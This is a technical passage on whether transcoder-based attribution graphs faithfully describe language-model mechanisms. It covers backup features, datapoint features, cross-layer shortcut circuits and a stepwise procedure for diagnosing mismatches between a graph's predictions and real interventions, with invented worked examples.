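Ablating two features separately and then together can show how the model combines them. Removing both and then restoring one at its original activation also helps. Researchers call the first kind of test noising and the second denoising. In the most common version, noising puts activations from an altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, and denoising puts activations from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt.

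The table shows both tests applied to the invented example. The first three rows assume that A and G each supply 1.5 units to C, and the last row uses the dormant feature D.

| Relation (invented example) | Fall in the logit: remove A | Remove the other | Remove both | Rise after removing both: restore A | Restore the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and G add up | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
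| Either A or G suffices | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Both A and G are needed | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D is a dormant backup for A | 0.6 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

Noising alone misses two causes when either is enough to produce the effect, and denoising alone misses them when both are needed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort the connections in a circuit. They label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

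The AND, OR and ADDER labels were tested in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect on the output. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. OR connections into a component almost always came from components with the same function, while AND connections tended to come from components with different functions.

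At least for a small model, this is the kind of evidence that Mueller had found lacking, although some of the OR connections may involve backups that respond to damage. The sorting also mislabels ADDER connections if one search keeps many more connections than the other. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't identify other relations, such as XOR, where either cause works alone but the two together do not.

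Both searches would miss a fully dormant backup. Its original activation is zero, so neither removing it nor restoring it changes anything. Mueller suggests also activating components that were inactive on the prompt. In the example, setting D to 1.8 would raise the logit. That would show that D can support the answer, but not that the model would use D if A failed.

Gong and colleagues test this directly by removing the main components first and then measuring how much more each remaining component matters than before. For two components, the increase is the interaction between them:

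interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the first − effect of removing the second

For A and D, the interaction is 2.4 − 0.6 − 0 = 1.8, which is what D adds once it is active. For A and G, the interaction is zero if their effects add, 2.4 if either one is enough, and −2.4 if both are needed.

In GPT-2 small, this method identified the eight known backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method applied only to the undamaged model. Removing other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, gave an AUROC of only 0.40, so the result depended on which heads were missing. Freezing the normalization denominators raised the score to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so most of that increase came from something other than normalization.

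Results outside this well-studied circuit were weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with measured repair in twelve other tests. The rank correlation was positive in eleven, but it averaged only 0.123.

They also held the eight backups at their original outputs while ablating the main heads, and the correct name's lead fell by another 0.57. An analyst can do the same with a suspected backup feature. If ablating A alone causes a fall of 0.6, and ablating A with D held at zero causes a fall of 2.4, D was making up for the other 1.8.

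Testing every combination isn't feasible, since a graph with 200 features has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Testing only pairs isn't enough, because if three causes each suffice, removing any two has no visible effect. The graph narrows the search for causes that were active on the prompt, because redundant features should have edges into the same target. For dormant causes, the candidates are the features that switch on in the local replacement model. Neither approach will find a backup that the transcoder hasn't learned, or one that works by changing where the model attends.

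## Can the graph describe a mechanism the model does not use?

The graph can describe a mechanism the model does not use, because different computations can produce the same outputs. If a transcoder learns a different computation from the MLP layer's, the attribution graph can be right about every value on the prompt and still mispredict what happens when an analyst changes one of them. Error nodes do not reveal this mismatch, because the transcoder may reproduce the layer's outputs without error.

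In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same sorted list by different steps. Olah argues that researchers at Anthropic underestimated the risk when they moved from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to transcoders. An SAE describes what a layer's activations contain, so any readable set of features that adds up to the activations is a valid description. A transcoder also describes how the layer computes its output, and that description can be wrong even if every feature has a clear meaning and the reconstruction is accurate.

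Olah built a small model in which a transcoder matches the activations as required and still gets the mechanism wrong. The requirement does limit how much the transcoders' computation can differ from the model's, because they have to match its activations at every layer, with one nonlinear step each time. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

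### Memorising one data point

The model takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two ReLU units per number are enough:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

The first unit handles positive values and the second handles negative ones, so each output depends on a single input. Olah trained a transcoder on random lists in which each number was either zero or between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovered this solution almost exactly.

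Olah then repeated one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), until it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature, which adds the following to the output:

p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This "datapoint feature" activates on p and writes p. It would be a good description of a model that had memorised p, but the absolute-value model processes p like any other list. The ordinary features for the first three inputs also changed and no longer activated on p.

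The sparsity penalty on p is lower with the datapoint feature, because the true solution needs three active features and the datapoint solution needs only one. If the penalty counts active features, it falls from 3 to 1. If it multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector, it falls from 3 to √3, or about 1.7. This reduction occurs only when p appears in the data, and Olah found that whether datapoint features form depends on the product of how often p is repeated and how strong the penalty is.

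With λ = 1 and b = 2 (values invented for illustration), the datapoint feature's output is exactly right on p but wrong on nearby inputs. The table covers the case where no other transcoder feature switches on.

| First three inputs | Output of the absolute-value model | Output of the datapoint feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
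| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

An attribution graph for p would have no error node and would show all three inputs feeding all three outputs. An analyst who removed the first input would expect every output to disappear, but two would stay the same. In practice, the ordinary features might switch back on as the input moved away from p and partly restore the outputs. The graph would leave these features out because they are inactive on p.

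### Matching the Jacobians

The false connections appear in the Jacobian, the table of sensitivities described earlier. For the first three inputs at p, the model's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The datapoint feature's Jacobian, with the same invented values, has 1s in all nine entries.

Olah therefore tried adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

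penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

In the example this penalty is 6, one for each false connection. Calculating it in full for a real layer would take a lot of compute. A faster version multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector and compares the results, which gives the same answer on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the datapoint feature, although the ordinary features for the first three inputs stayed slightly distorted.

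Training can also satisfy the Jacobian penalty unhelpfully, by using features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature has a steep slope but is barely active, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding little to the sparsity penalty. Sparsity penalties that come closer to counting active features discourage this.

Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things. When that feature is active, the layer's Jacobian should have one large component for it and nine small ones that are by-products of the sharing. A transcoder that reproduced all ten would model the by-products too. Olah asks readers to treat all of this as preliminary and with low confidence.

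### Transcoders trained on real layers

Nobody knows the true mechanism of a real MLP layer, but researchers can still compare its Jacobian with the transcoder's. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues did this in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, using the same 18-layer model as Ameisen and colleagues. The two Jacobians appeared to become less similar as the transcoders grew.

Their alternative replaces features with a sparse mixture of linear transforms, or MOLT:

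output = Σ φ(e_t·x − b_t) × U_t V_t x

Each transform t switches on for certain inputs, as a feature does, but it multiplies the whole input by a matrix, U_t V_t, instead of writing along one fixed direction. With the same number of active units, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian similarity than transcoders. This is partly because a transcoder with 88 active features can respond to at most 88 independent directions of change, however well researchers train it, while an MLP can respond to many more.

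Lindsey, Chen and colleagues use addition as their motivating example. Transcoders describe addition as a lookup table, with features for individual cases such as "_6 + _9". Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically so that a few simple transformations can add them. Lindsey and colleagues call the lookup table accurate in some sense, but say it misses structure in the model. An analyst who relied on the table might expect to disable one pair of digits without affecting the others, which would be hard if all the pairs share the same mechanism.

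The limit on directions doesn't fully explain the low similarity. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only an MLP's most active neurons, matching the number of active transcoder features, so the same limit applied to both. In late layers, the neurons' Jacobian was still more similar to the full MLP's than the transcoder's was, by 0.1 to 0.2.

They also found that all of the 0.3 similarity mentioned earlier came from transcoder features that each nearly duplicate a single neuron, with an encoder and a decoder that point the same way as that neuron's input and output weights. The remaining features together reached a similarity of only about 0.05.

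The remaining features also depend heavily on chance. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder with about a million features twice, from different random starting points, only 22,000 features in one run had a close match in the other. Nearly half of those matched features were near-copies of neurons. The unmatched features aren't necessarily wrong, because one mechanism can have several valid descriptions. But the two runs produced mostly different features for the same layer, so a feature's appearance in a graph is weak evidence that the model has a corresponding part.

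An experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows how hard it is to tell a spurious feature from a redundant one. Earlier research had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. In a transcoder for that layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features that write to the same part of the residual stream. Of these, 63 align closely with the neurons and 24 align less closely.

| Features ablated | Accuracy on addition |
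|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 aligned features | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

They interpret the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 did far more damage than removing the 63, which is hard to explain if the other 24 do nothing. A simpler reading is that the 24 carry information the model needs only when the 63 are missing.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a test network whose true components are known. The vectors that transcoder features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. The paper argues that a transcoder has to reproduce the layer's behaviour, so it cannot use the convenient but unfaithful solutions available to an SAE. Olah's datapoint feature is a counterexample to the claim that a transcoder can never use such solutions.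 The transcoders' reconstruction error was only 0.01, so components that are only roughly right can produce almost perfect outputs.

### A two-step circuit described as one step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can diverge from the model in another way, because an early feature that writes directly to a late layer can supply the result of a calculation without the steps in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, demonstrates this in a small model that computes a logical expression:

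(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false, and the researchers set the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, both are 0. The sum e + f is therefore 1 when a XOR b is true and 0 otherwise, and g + h does the same for c and d. The second layer has one neuron, which is active only if both are true:

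i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table instead. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote both the first layer's output and the final answer. The other four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the matching intermediate values. Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) trained on the same data learned the second step correctly, with an encoder that reads only e, f, g and h.

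A graph built from this CLT has edges from the inputs to e, f, g, h and i, but none from e, f, g or h to i. The table shows what that implies when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1.

| Change | i in the model | i according to the CLT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Change the input b to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Set e to 0 between the two layers | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the second-layer neuron | 0 | 1 |

Changing the inputs cannot expose the shortcut, because the CLT gives the right output for all 16. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* observes that two mechanisms are equally faithful under a test that compares outputs if their outputs always agree. Intervening between the layers does expose the shortcut, because the model could no longer compute the expression when the researchers blocked the second layer from reading the first layer's results.

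The same thing could happen in this report's invented example. Suppose a CLT has no feature C, and A's decoder instead adds 2.4 to the logit directly. C's other inputs add the remaining 1.2 in the same way.

| Intervention (invented example) | Fall in the logit predicted by the graph without C | Fall in the underlying model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Ablate A but hold C at its original value | 2.4 | 0 |
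| Remove C's contribution | 0 | 3.6 |
| Set A to −2 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

An analyst who ablated only A would find the graph accurate. The last row differs because the shortcut also lost C's threshold, so the local replacement model would get that row wrong too.

Constrained patching can hide the problem. If the patched range includes the layer that the shortcut writes to, the patch itself lowers the logit by 2.4, and the experiment would confirm the direct edge whatever the model's own MLP does. The results can contradict the graph only if the patch ends before the skipped step.

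### Why extra decoders are cheap

A CLT already needs active features in its first layer to reconstruct that layer, and giving them more decoders adds little to the penalty. So the penalty may not prevent shortcuts, even though approximating a deep calculation in one step usually takes many more units.

Some CLTs simply keep a fixed number of features active. Extra decoders then cost nothing. Others multiply each feature's activation by the length of its decoder. To find that length, they join the decoders for all the layers into one long vector. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the joined vector has length

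√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √N

N separate features that each write to one layer incur a total penalty of N. For ten layers, that is 10, compared with about 3.2 for a single feature that writes to all ten. Extending a feature from nine layers to ten adds about 0.16 to the penalty, while a new feature for the tenth layer would add 1.

CLT designers want some of this saving. Several layers sometimes build up the same feature together, as if they were one large MLP, and a CLT can represent it once instead of repeating it in every layer. The penalty does not distinguish this case from one where the CLT skips a calculation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* distinguishes them by whether the later layer needs the earlier layer's result. Cutting the connection between two layers should break the behaviour if the second transforms what the first produced, but leave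 it intact if both merely add to the same feature.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

If CLTs favour shortcuts, their early layers should have unusually many active features. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and about 12 to 15 active per layer on average. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. In the PLTs, which the researchers also trained jointly, every layer had a similar number. The imbalance therefore comes from something about the CLT rather than from the activations it has to reconstruct.

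They also built graphs for several dozen prompts on Gemma-2 2B and added up the positive contributions of each layer's features to the top answer. With PLTs, the total grew roughly in a straight line with depth. With a CLT, nearly all of it came from the first two layers. This comparison is less controlled because it used existing transcoders from two different groups. Neither result shows that a CLT skipped a real step, since features that several layers build up together would also move into early layers.

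Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related pattern in two public CLTs, for Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more of a feature's output goes to later layers, the less the feature resembles any single neuron in its own layer, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They suggest that the connections across layers may not be faithful, but call the analysis preliminary. Here too, a feature that the model does compute across several layers would show the same pattern, because no single neuron computes it.

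Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model answers "Denmark". Their PLT graph for this prompt contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph reduces that path to features in layer 1. This makes it much easier to read, and safer in one respect, because a single missing feature in a long chain can prevent an analyst from tracing it further back.

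But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph lacks this loop. If the model contains it, suppressing the Denmark features partway through the model should also weaken later Copenhagen features. The CLT graph implies no such effect, because its Copenhagen features are all in layer 1, before any Denmark feature could influence them. Ameisen and colleagues count the omission as unfaithful only to the extent that the model really has the loop.

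### Two accounts of a software licence

The most detailed comparison uses the MIT License, a standard text that programmers attach to free software. The license contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and when Gemma-2 2B is given the text up to "and/or", it predicts "sell" almost every time.

In the PLT graph, two groups of features combine to produce the answer. One promotes forms of "sell", including "selling" and "sold". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes verbs in that form, such as "edit" and "build". The model seems to apply ordinary grammar, with a small amount of memorised information supplying the particular verb. In the CLT graph, the "sell" feature connects mostly to features in the first two layers that identify individual tokens or are always active. This looks like pure memorisation, and the researchers found no counterpart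 to the grammar features.

To check that the grammar features weren't specific to the licence, they wrote 20 other prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others. Setting the features to −0.7 times their original values changed the licence's next word from "sell" to "selling". On an invented licence, the same change favoured words such as "publishing" and "printing". An analyst with only the CLT graph would have had no reason to expect these results.

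The steering result is weaker evidence for the PLT graph than it appears. One of the two steered features is in the last of the model's 26 layers and the other is three layers earlier, so both write almost directly to the logits. Both promote present-tense verbs, so steering them negatively will almost certainly favour other forms, whether or not the model uses them as the graph shows. The experiment shows that the features' directions affect the output, but not whether the model computes them from the list of verbs as the PLT graph indicates.

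The researchers accept that the CLT could be right here, in which case the model really uses a lookup table and the PLTs invented the structure in between. Olah's toy model gives a reason to doubt both, because the MIT License is a repeated data point. Training on enough copies of it favours learning a datapoint feature, both in any transcoder and in the language model itself. A memorising feature in the graph could therefore come from the transcoder's training or from the model's own mechanism.

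Lange, a co-author of the study, mentions that the CLTs did badly on memorised sequences, which complicates this. Those sequences ought to be the easiest to handle with a lookup table, and the researchers could not explain the result.

### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the predictions are right?

Some readers of the study questioned whether a shortcut is a fault. One argued that a single layer can compute the logical expression, so it may not matter that the CLT describes it that way. Another cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than +1 and −1.

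The suggested test can separate the two mechanisms. Suppose a shortcut feature computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), an invented formula that matches the model on every binary (±1) input. If a is 1.5, b is −1.5, and c and d are both 1, the model's first layer gives e = 2 and its second gives i = 1, but the shortcut gives 0. The shortcut applies only one threshold, so it can't reproduce a calculation with a threshold at each step.

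Lange replied that unfaithful mechanisms can pass even this kind of test. Two models might both multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their outputs would always match, but an explanation of how one multiplies would be false of the other.

That difference may not matter for predicting how a model responds to new text. It does matter when an analyst intervenes inside the model, because stopping the repeated addition halfway gives a different result from stopping the school method halfway. A shallow graph can therefore predict the effects of changed inputs and early features well enough, but fail when the analyst changes an intermediate step that the graph leaves out.

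Using PLTs instead doesn't rule out this problem, because they can learn datapoint features too. In the layer-by-layer tests described earlier, PLTs and CLTs predicted the direction of disturbances about equally well. If the two graphs disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

### Attempts to train the shortcut away

The study proposed several remedies, including limiting how many layers a feature can write to and rewarding features whose activity tracks the model's own neurons. The study presented a third as the most promising: measure the length of each layer's decoder separately and add up the lengths, so that the penalty for writing to N layers grows with N instead of √N. None of these had been tested when the study was first published, and the abstract of the ICML version reports no remedy.

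A commenter who tried the summed penalty on CLTs for Qwen 3 models saw little change in how unevenly the active features were spread across layers. Decoder lengths also varied more, which made training harder to tune.

The shape of the penalty may explain this result. The commenter's version applied tanh, which levels off at 1, to each feature's penalty. Some of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained do the same, but multiply the penalty by 4 first. If a feature writes a vector of length 0.1 to each of ten layers, the final penalties are as follows.

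| Way of writing to ten layers (invented numbers) | Penalty |
|---|---|
| One feature, decoders joined into one vector | tanh(4 × 0.32) ≈ 0.85 |
| One feature, decoder lengths added up | tanh(4 × 1) ≈ 1.00 |
| Ten separate features | 10 × tanh(4 × 0.1) ≈ 3.80 |

Adding up the lengths barely raises the penalty on the shortcut, which stays far below the penalty on ten features. Applying tanh to each layer's decoder separately would remove the difference, although no published test shows whether that would make the graphs more faithful. Even then, skipping a step would carry the same penalty as representing it, and nothing in the loss would favour representing it.

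Shabalin and Piotrowski tried a more direct approach with PLTs, starting each feature's encoder at an MLP neuron's input direction instead of a random one. After training, 92% of encoders still resembled a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoder reached the same reconstruction loss sooner. This shows that training can produce very different features with equally accurate reconstructions, depending on where it starts. They did not test whether graphs built from these features predict interventions better.

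## How can an analyst find the cause of a particular mismatch?

An analyst can repeat the same intervention several times, letting one more part of the model respond each time, and see when the result changes. An attribution graph treats feature thresholds, MLPs, normalization and attention differently from a real intervention, so changing these one at a time splits the mismatch into four steps.

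*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no standalone audit of how faithful attribution graphs are, and nobody seems to have published the full sequence of comparisons for even one prompt. The procedure described here is an illustration that combines comparisons researchers have made separately.

### Setting up the runs

Run 0 is the graph's linear prediction. The analyst adds up the signed effects of all paths from the changed feature to the logit. If W is the matrix of virtual weights between the active nodes, the effect of one unit of the feature is the matching entry of

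W + W² + W³ + …

This resembles the influence formula, but the weights keep their signs and sizes. In the invented example, it gives 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 per unit of A, or −2.4 for ablating A.

An analyst should add up the edges into a feature using the full graph, because pruning removes real contributions. *DifFRACT* checked whether these edges add up to the feature's preactivation, after subtracting a constant. In FLUX.1[schnell], the total was off by a median of 6.5% for image features and 4.2% for text features, mainly because the tracing had dropped very small edges. Pruning raised these figures to 10.9% and 8.3%, and the worst graphs were off by about 30%.

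Run 1 makes the change in the local replacement model, so features can cross their thresholds and inactive ones can switch on. This requires running the transcoders. *DifFRACT*'s code has a faster mode for tracing edges that skips the transcoders and returns the recorded MLP outputs, so an intervention in that mode would miss every knock-on effect.

Run 2 puts the real MLPs back but keeps attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. Code written for tracing may not keep them fixed either. Hanna and Ameisen freeze both by detaching them in PyTorch, which stops gradients from flowing through them. But the model still recomputes detached quantities whenever their inputs change, so to freeze them during an intervention, the analyst has to overwrite them with the recorded values.

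Run 3 lets the model recompute its normalization denominators. Run 4 also lets it recompute attention, which makes it the real intervention.

The change to the feature must be the same in every run. This is simple for a PLT feature, but a CLT feature also needs the same patched range each time. Otherwise, the runs will differ in more than the component under test.

It also helps to do every run once without an intervention, which should return the original logit apart from rounding. *DifFRACT* made this check on 512 prompts, using the local replacement model for one of the generator's four passes at a time. Replacing the last pass gave practically the same results as the original, while replacing the first gave an average cosine similarity of 0.985 because the later passes amplified small rounding errors. An analyst shouldn't interpret a difference between runs that is no larger than this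 kind of background error.

### Adding up the steps

Suppose that ablating A in the invented example gives these results.

| Run (invented example) | Change in the logit | Step from the previous run |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Graph arithmetic | −2.4 | |
| 1. Local replacement model, with thresholds and silent features | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| 2. Real MLPs, with normalization and attention frozen | −1.8 | −1.2 |
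| 3. Normalization free | −1.8 | 0 |
| 4. Attention free (the real intervention) | −1.3 | +0.5 |

If R₀ to R₄ are the five results, the intermediate ones cancel when we add the steps:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃) = R₄ − R₀

Here the steps sum to 1.8 − 1.2 + 0 + 0.5 = +1.1, which accounts for the whole mismatch between −2.4 and −1.3, although each step still needs an interpretation.

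The first step could come from D, the dormant backup described earlier, which switches on when A is removed and adds 1.8 to the logit. With the real MLPs, only 0.6 of the loss is recovered, so the transcoders overstate the recovery by 1.2. Unfreezing normalization makes no difference. Unfreezing attention restores another 0.5, perhaps because a head reads similar information from another token.

The errors in the first two steps largely cancel, so an analyst who compared only the graph with the real MLPs would see a gap of 0.6 and might think the graph was nearly right. Correcting just one of the errors could widen the gap. For example, adding D to the graph would change its prediction from −2.4 to −0.6 and double its distance from the real MLPs' result of −1.8.

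Cancellation also makes percentages misleading. The first step is 164% of the total mismatch and the second is −109%, so reporting the steps in logits is clearer.

Effects can cancel within a step too. Normalization might strengthen one feature that raises the logit and another that lowers it, leaving the logit unchanged. An analyst could detect this by comparing feature activations as well as logits across runs.

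A much smaller intervention can help interpret the steps. In the earlier example, D's preactivation was 0.8 with A present, and its threshold was 1. Reducing A by only 10% raises D's preactivation to 0.9, so D stays inactive and both the graph and the local replacement model give −0.24. If the real MLPs also give −0.24, the error of 1.2 probably involved D or something else that appears only with larger changes. If they give −0.36, the transcoders are inaccurate even for small changes in A.

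### The order of the runs matters

The order in which the analyst frees the components doesn't affect the total mismatch, but it can affect each component's share. Suppose that freeing attention first changes the result from −1.8 to −1.5, and then freeing normalization brings it to −1.3.

| Order (invented example) | Step for normalization | Step for attention |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization first | 0 | +0.5 |
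| Attention first | +0.2 | +0.3 |

This could happen if the shift in attention brings in new information that changes the length of the residual stream. Normalization then matters only once attention has shifted. The two components together account for 0.5 in either order, but 0.2 of that requires both to be free.

Averaging over the orders gives 0.1 for normalization and 0.4 for attention. This average, called a Shapley value, divides the total fairly but hides the interaction, so reporting both orders is more informative.

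The order in which an analyst restores parts of the real model affects which questions the tests can answer. For example, Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization denominators cause the errors in size. An analyst could test this by unfreezing the denominators while the transcoders are still in place. If the predicted sizes then came close to the real ones, the suspicion would be right.

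### Which comparisons researchers have made

Published studies usually compare two runs that differ in several ways. Ameisen and colleagues' layer-by-layer test froze attention in both models but let the underlying model recompute its normalization denominators, so its result combined the effects of the MLPs and normalization. In the invented example, this test would compare −0.6 with −1.8, and the analyst could not tell which of the two caused the difference.

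Ameisen and colleagues' case studies compare the graph with an intervention that keeps attention frozen, which in this example means comparing the graph's −2.4 with the intervention's −1.8. The interventions in *DifFRACT* and in Birardi and Paulo's work let the whole model respond, so they correspond to the −1.3. All of these tests check signs, rankings or whether the answer switched, rather than subtracting a predicted logit change from a measured one as the procedure does.

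Ameisen and colleagues isolated attention more directly in the multiple-choice example, and Kamath and colleagues did the same in the "Aunt Sally" example. For normalization, Gong and colleagues compared frozen and free denominators, but they ablated attention heads instead of transcoder features.

Researchers have studied the effect of thresholds and silent features the least. *DifFRACT* doesn't test interventions in the local replacement model, on the grounds that they must agree with the graph by definition. This holds only while the same features stay active, which *DifFRACT* states as an assumption when it describes the model as linear. In the invented example, D breaks that assumption and produces the largest step.

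### What the real MLPs cannot settle

A mismatch that appears when the real MLPs replace the transcoders has two possible explanations. They look the same because, in either case, the gap between the transcoder and the MLP at each layer is the change in the reconstruction error, e(x₁) − e(x₀).

In the invented example, D may be a good description of a real backup that recovers 1.8, while some part of the MLP that no feature represents cancels 1.2 of that. The graph would then be incomplete. Or the model may have no such backup and recover 0.6 through a different calculation, in which case the graph describes the wrong mechanism. Both possibilities give −0.6 with the transcoders and −1.8 with the real MLPs.

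An analyst can't identify the cause of a mismatch from the size of the error nodes on the original prompt alone. In *DifFRACT*'s pruned graphs, error nodes supplied on average 30% of the preactivation being explained for image features and 3.5% for text features, yet the graphs of image features ranked the effects of ablations more accurately.

Repeating the intervention on other prompts is more useful. If the transcoder is only missing a component, the extra error should mostly appear on prompts where that component matters. If the error persists on prompts that the transcoder reconstructs almost perfectly, it becomes more likely that the transcoder has learned a wrong mechanism, as in Olah's absolute-value model. This isn't conclusive, because a missing component might be inactive until the intervention activates it.

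An analyst can repeat the test with a second type of transcoder to see how much the result depends on the first. Suppose a CLT gives −0.6 and a set of PLTs gives −1.8, the same as the real MLPs. The CLT is wrong about this intervention, although the PLTs could be right by luck. If both give −0.6, they may lack the same component or share a bias from training.

To compare a CLT and a PLT fairly, the analyst has to apply the same disturbance to both replacement models. The two don't share features, so ablating "the Texas feature" in each could remove different amounts of information. The analyst can instead add the same vector to the residual stream in both. The vector's size also matters, because normalised error depends on it. When Ameisen and colleagues compared PLTs with CLTs, they scaled each disturbance so that it changed the next layer by a fixed proportion.

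The most direct way to test for a skipped step is to cut the link between two layers, as in the Boolean model described earlier. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* recommends this over removing a neuron, because removing a neuron disrupts the behaviour whether the layers work in sequence or side by side. If cutting the link breaks the behaviour, a graph without that link is wrong.

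The study also proposes a simpler sign, taking nearly perpendicular outputs from the two layers as clear evidence of a two-step calculation. That claim seems too strong, because two layers can write unrelated information independently. Perpendicular directions suggest that the layers are not building up the same feature, but an analyst has to cut the link between them to learn whether the second uses the first's result.

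Cutting a link is harder in a language model than in the Boolean model, where each quantity has a separate part of the residual stream. Blocking one direction in a language model may also remove other information that the second layer uses.

### What current tools can freeze

The *circuit-tracer* library, by Hanna and colleagues, covers part of this procedure. An analyst can set any feature at a given layer and token to a new value, and the library returns the new logits and feature activations. It offers constrained patching and direct-effects patching, but the default is iterative patching. The default relies on the transcoders for indirect effects, so an analyst who uses it shouldn't assume that the result comes entirely from the real MLPs.

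Neither the *circuit-tracer* paper nor the package documentation describes separate switches for attention patterns and normalization denominators. An analyst can record the patterns and denominators before and after an intervention to check which of them it holds fixed.

The analyst can still do the missing runs with some programming. By default, *circuit-tracer* uses TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's internal activations, and it allows any intervention that TransformerLens does. The analyst can save the attention patterns and denominators from an undisturbed run and write them back during the intervention. *circuit-tracer* can also use NNsight, a similar library that works with more models, but its documentation describes this version as experimental, slower and possibly missing some functions. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes interventions written in ordinary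 PyTorch code, including custom attention mechanisms.

The choice of model limits the second-transcoder test. The documentation lists both PLTs and CLTs for Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B. It lists only PLTs for the Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families, and only a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI.

Analysts can also train a second transcoder themselves. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library for training CLTs and reports training one for Llama-3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs. The library passes its CLTs to *circuit-tracer* for tracing and interventions. The resulting graphs also treat attention as fixed, which Draye and colleagues name as a limitation to address next.

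Users can steer features in Gemma-2 2B on Neuronpedia without programming, which is enough for a quick test of a graph. If attention is the cause of the mismatch, they can look for the reason in Neuronpedia's graphs with attention nodes, which are available for Qwen3-1.7B.

### Matching causes to tests

Several causes can contribute to one mismatch, so more than one row of this table may apply.

| Cause | Telltale result | Deciding test |
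|---|---|---|
| Fault in the intervention | The result depends heavily on the patched range or on how the analyst applies the change | Fix the MLP outputs in advance, try other ranges, and recalculate the prediction for the exact change made |
| Threshold or silent feature | The graph's arithmetic and the local replacement model disagree | Find the features that switched on or off, and hold them at their original values |
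| Redundant active sources | Removing either source does little | Remove both together |
| Change in the reconstruction error | The local replacement model and the real MLPs disagree, mainly on prompts with large errors | Repeat on other prompts, and check whether another transcoder represents the missing part |
| Wrong mechanism in the transcoder | The same disagreement, even on prompts with very small errors | Cut the link between two layers, and compare a PLT with a CLT |
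| Normalization | The result changes when the denominators are free, and readings at one token and layer change by the same factor | Restore the original denominators at that token and layer |
| Shift in attention | The result changes when attention is free | Free a few heads at a time, then trace their scores with QK attributions |
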